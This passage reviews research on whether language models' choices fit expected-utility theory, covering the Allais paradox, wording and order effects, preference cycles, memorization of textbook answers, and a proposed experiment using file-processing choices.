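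A model can have a small average error and still make Allais's choices. If the utilities of nothing, 100 million francs and 500 million francs are 0, 1 and 1.1, then p₁ and q₁ both have an expected utility of 1, and p₂ and q₂ both have 0.11. A model that valued p₁ and q₂ only 0.01 too highly would choose p₁ over q₁ and q₂ over p₂, as Allais's prudent man does. Testing independence requires pairs of lotteries built for the purpose, because a sample of ordinary lotteries can miss such violations.

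Consistent preferences can still be unacceptable. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This agrees with Shah's point that the axioms don't determine an agent's goals.

### Does one ranking explain the answers?

The main criticism of such results is that the answers depend on wording and order. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B." Mazeika and colleagues argue that models answer this way when they are indifferent between the outcomes but have to choose. They averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and found that the utilities then fit the answers much better.

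The better fit supports treating these answers as ties, but an even split could have other causes. The model may not be comparing the outcomes at all, or it may have one of Thornley's preferential gaps. Adding a small bonus to one outcome would help distinguish a gap from indifference.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it with seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and other labels for the options. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. This suggests that the broad ranking is stable, but the correlation across hundreds of very different outcomes can be high even if many similar ones switch places. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in twelve models choosing between investments. The models ranked investments consistently and avoided clearly worse ones, but how strongly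 they preferred one investment to another changed with an option's position on the list or the addition of a third option that nobody should want. These changes affected the choice only when two options were nearly tied.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) raised a deeper objection in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four areas, using four wordings and both orders of presentation. If a model has one ranking and the same amount of noise for every item, and it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The models broke this rule more often than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

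The rule does not strictly apply to Mazeika and colleagues' method, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. If A has the highest average utility but a very large variance, a model may pick B over C almost always but A over C only slightly more than half the time. However, no version of the method allows majority choices to form a cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

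They suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use a different one on different occasions. Suppose it is equally likely to use each of these:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

It will then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, even though each answer comes from a consistent ranking. Mixtures of this kind often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did, but a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B in three of the four areas. The results may also differ from those of Mazeika and colleagues because of the questions, since ranking a parrot against a child's life is easier than ranking 50 possible victims of a car accident.

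### Remembered answers and actual decisions

The paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg appear in many textbooks, papers and web pages, which usually give both the common human choice and the choice that expected utility theory recommends. A model could repeat either one, so the unanimous answers to Ellsberg's problem and some of the answers that satisfy the axioms may come from memorized text.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of similar memorization in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure each model's capability. Web searches found evidence of exposure for 13.8 percent of the material, and tests of the models' behavior suggested 72.5 percent. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the wording. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers in classic gambles to reduce the risk of memorization, but a model may still recognize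 a familiar type of problem.

A model's answers may also differ from what it does in a task. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), models judged whether it was permissible to divert a runaway trolley and, in another version, decided whether to divert it. Many approved of the action but didn't take it, or took it after judging it impermissible. Even the second version was only a written question. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities still did not predict many of the choices.

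A utility function that fits a model's choices well also shows only that the model chooses as if it were maximizing that function. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) recommends checking that a utility function predicts a model's choices before interpreting the function's shape. Even then, different explanations can fit the same choices. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, developed a measure of how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility and applied it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method could estimate this closeness fairly precisely but had trouble separating beliefs from utilities. For example, a model that avoids a bet may consider winning unlikely or place little value on the prize.

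Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. The activity therefore contains information about the utilities, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose. To test that, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the choices change as predicted.

### How to tell imitation from agreement with the norm

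A better experiment would hide Allais's problem in ordinary work and make the model act on its choice. Suppose a software agent has to process files and can use either of two methods:

| Choice | Safer method | Riskier method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 files for certain | 10% chance of *y* files, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of none |
| Second | 11% chance of 100 files, otherwise none | 10% chance of *y* files, otherwise none |

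The researchers raise *y* until the agent switches to the riskier method. Under expected utility theory, the agent must switch at the same value of *y* in both choices, whatever its attitude to risk. Someone with Allais's preferences would need a larger *y* in the first choice. Random answers can also look like Allais's pattern, and comparing switching points reduces this problem. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) examines the problem in human experiments.

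The researchers would give the same choices to people, and give the agent the textbook version as well. The three explanations then lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Textbook version | File version |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats the recommended answer | Satisfies independence | Often violates it |
| The model imitates people | Usual human violations | Violations where people also have them |
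| The model follows the norm | Satisfies independence | Same switching point in both choices |

To test the bridge premise, researchers would also have to vary the training. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, so such experiments are feasible. Researchers could train identical copies of a model on other tasks, scoring one copy by its average result and another by its worst result in a hundred attempts. If selection in training produces expected utility maximizers, the two switching points should move together in the first copy but not necessarily in the second.
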